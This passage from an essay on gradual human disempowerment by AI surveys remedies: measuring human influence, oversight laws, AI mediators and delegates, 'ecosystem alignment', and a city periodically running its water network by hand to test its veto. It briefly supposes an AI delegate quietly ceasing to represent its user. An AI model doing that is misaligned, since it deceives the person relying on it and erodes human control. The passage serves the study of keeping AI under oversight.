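Mowshowitz takes the danger seriously and wrote in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knew of no good solution. Kulveit and colleagues also think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan, but they suggest several places to start.

Governments could measure how much influence people still have, for example by tracking labour's share of income, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, or how complicated laws have become. Economists have long measured labour's share of income, but the other two measures are mostly ideas. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes that figures on AI use do not separate uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. A programmer who lets AI write all her code may get much more done and still choose what to build. Interviews could help to tell the difference. Sharma and colleagues' study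 of conversations with Claude partly tests such measurement, but it covered individual users, not institutions.

Laws could limit AI's influence directly by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, or taxing the revenue they generate. Human oversight has been tested far more than the others, and reviewers often miss the errors they are supposed to catch. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more money a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind others.

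People could also gain better ways to influence decisions, such as faster democratic procedures or AI delegates that argue for their interests. Tessler and colleagues' trials of an AI mediator give some evidence that AI can help groups agree, but those groups could not make binding decisions. AI delegates would be harder to test, because a person who relies on one to follow politics may not notice when it stops representing her.

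The most ambitious proposal, which Kulveit and colleagues call "ecosystem alignment", is to work out how a whole society of people and AI systems could continue to serve human interests. This is still a research question, and nobody can test an answer until researchers agree on what success would look like.

A single institution can at least find out whether its own veto still works. The city could switch off its water AI for one day every few months, run the network by hand and record how much worse it ran than with the AI. If the gap kept growing, the city would know that it was becoming less able to stop the AI, and could hire and train engineers while some of the experienced ones were still there to teach them.
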